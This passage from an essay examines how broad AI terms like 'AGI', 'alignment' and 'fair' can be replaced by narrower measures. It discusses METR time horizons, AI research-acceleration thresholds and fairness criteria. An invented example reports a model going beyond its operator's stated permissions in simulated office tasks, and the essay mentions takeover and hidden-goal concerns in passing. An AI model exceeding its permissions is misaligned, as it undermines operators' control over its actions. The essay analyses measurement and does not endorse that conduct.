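where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The agent then has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 20% on an eight-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

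In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR's original chart showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements and found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

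A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. It also doesn't mean that AI can do everything a person does in two hours. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making real coffee. The November update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

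The table scores the time horizon by Carnap's standards, as a replacement for "AGI".

| Standard | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Low | Most people mean much more by AGI than software and related work |
| Exactness | Fairly high | The procedure is explicit, but the estimates are rough |
| Fruitfulness | High for software, doubtful elsewhere | It reveals a steady trend that people can use to make predictions |
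| Simplicity | Medium | It is a single number, but one that people easily misread |

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 10-hour horizon into one of about 4 or 23 hours.

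Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The most serious doubt is whether time horizons carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of time horizons at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google had found in their own research work. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The true gap could be smaller, because the estimates were extrapolated from models' scores on other benchmarks and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, the time horizon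 seems to be a good way to make "how hard a well-specified software task AI can do" precise, but a poor way to define "AGI".

### Thresholds for automating AI research

Companies have also set goals and safety thresholds for particular abilities. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if its effect, measured against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold is closer to what worries people than "AGI" is, because faster AI research could leave less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

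OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met another goal of this kind, an "automated research intern". OpenAI meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is more useful to debate than whether AGI has arrived. But the definition leaves out how often the system must succeed and how much direction it may receive, and OpenAI relied on its own measurements.

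Even when outsiders know what to look for, they may be unable to check such claims, because a narrower term can't give them access to the evidence or settle how to interpret it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the well-chosen question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

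### Saying what is aligned with what

Jha and colleagues recommend keeping the word "alignment" but always naming the object and the target, and labeling the proxy that researchers measure. For example, when researchers who worry about an AI takeover study the apparent preferences of present models, Jha and colleagues suggest calling the proxy "preference alignment". A model has preference alignment if it has something like preferences and they are desirable by a stated standard.

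The label separates three questions that "alignment" combines: whether the model has preferences at all, whether the standard is good, and whether the result is any evidence about takeover. A critic can then reject a study's conclusion about takeover and still accept its measurements.

Jha and colleagues also want researchers to identify the source of a harm. Facial recognition may misidentify darker-skinned people because the training data included too few of them. It may also harm them because the police use it unjustly. More varied data would reduce the first problem but could make the second worse. Researchers who claim to have made the system "more aligned with society" should therefore say which problem they mean.

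Suppose a company announces "our most aligned model". An invented version in the form that Jha and colleagues recommend might be:

> In 1,000 simulated office tasks, the model went beyond its operator's stated permissions in 12, compared with 20 for our previous model. An AI grader made the judgements.

The object is now the model's actions in simulated office work, the target is the operator's stated permissions, and the proxy is the number of violations the grader found. A reader can also see that the evidence is weak. If both models were equally careful, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The new claim does not cover hidden goals or effects on society, so the company would need other results to support a claim as broad as "most aligned".

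### Naming a fairness criterion

A court that calls its risk tool "fair" could instead say that a high-risk flag is equally likely to be correct for Black and white defendants. Anyone with the records could then check the claim, and a defendant's lawyer would know to ask about the error rates it leaves out.

Exact criteria have also been fruitful in Carnap's sense. Because each criterion had a mathematical form, Kleinberg and colleagues could prove that some of them conflict, which would have been impossible with the everyday sense of "fair".

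But after naming a criterion, the court still has to choose which groups to compare, how large a difference to accept, and whether arrests are a good enough stand-in for crimes. It also has to decide whether this criterion matters more than the ones given up for it. Strawson's objection is strongest here. A defendant who asks whether a court treated her fairly wants to know whether it wronged her, and "the tool has predictive parity" doesn't answer that.

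### Reasons to keep the broad words

The best argument for keeping the broad words is that they let people object when a measure leaves out something that matters. If "fair" officially meant "has equal error rates", nobody could use the word to complain that a tool with equal error rates was getting people jailed for crimes they had not committed. Researchers need the broad concept for the same reason when they check a test's construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure.

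Broad words also let people name a shared concern before anyone knows how to measure it. Toner accepts that love, justice and freedom are useful concepts, though fuzzy. People who worry about hidden goals and people who worry about discrimination can both ask whether a model is aligned, and each group may learn of a danger it had not considered.

A company can also pass a narrow test while the concern behind the test remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities. Anyone who used the index score in place of "can do the job" would have missed this.

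But a company can use the same broad words to claim more than it has shown. A reasonable compromise is to use broad words for questions and narrow ones for answers. A regulator could ask whether a lender is fair, and the lender could reply with its error rates, its approval rates and what it knows about their causes. The regulator would still have to judge whether the answer was good enough, and could ask for another measure if it wasn't.

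METR changed its own measure in a similar way. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November it had added longer tasks and some that require judgement, because it wanted to know how close AI was to automating AI research and could no longer find out from the old tasks.
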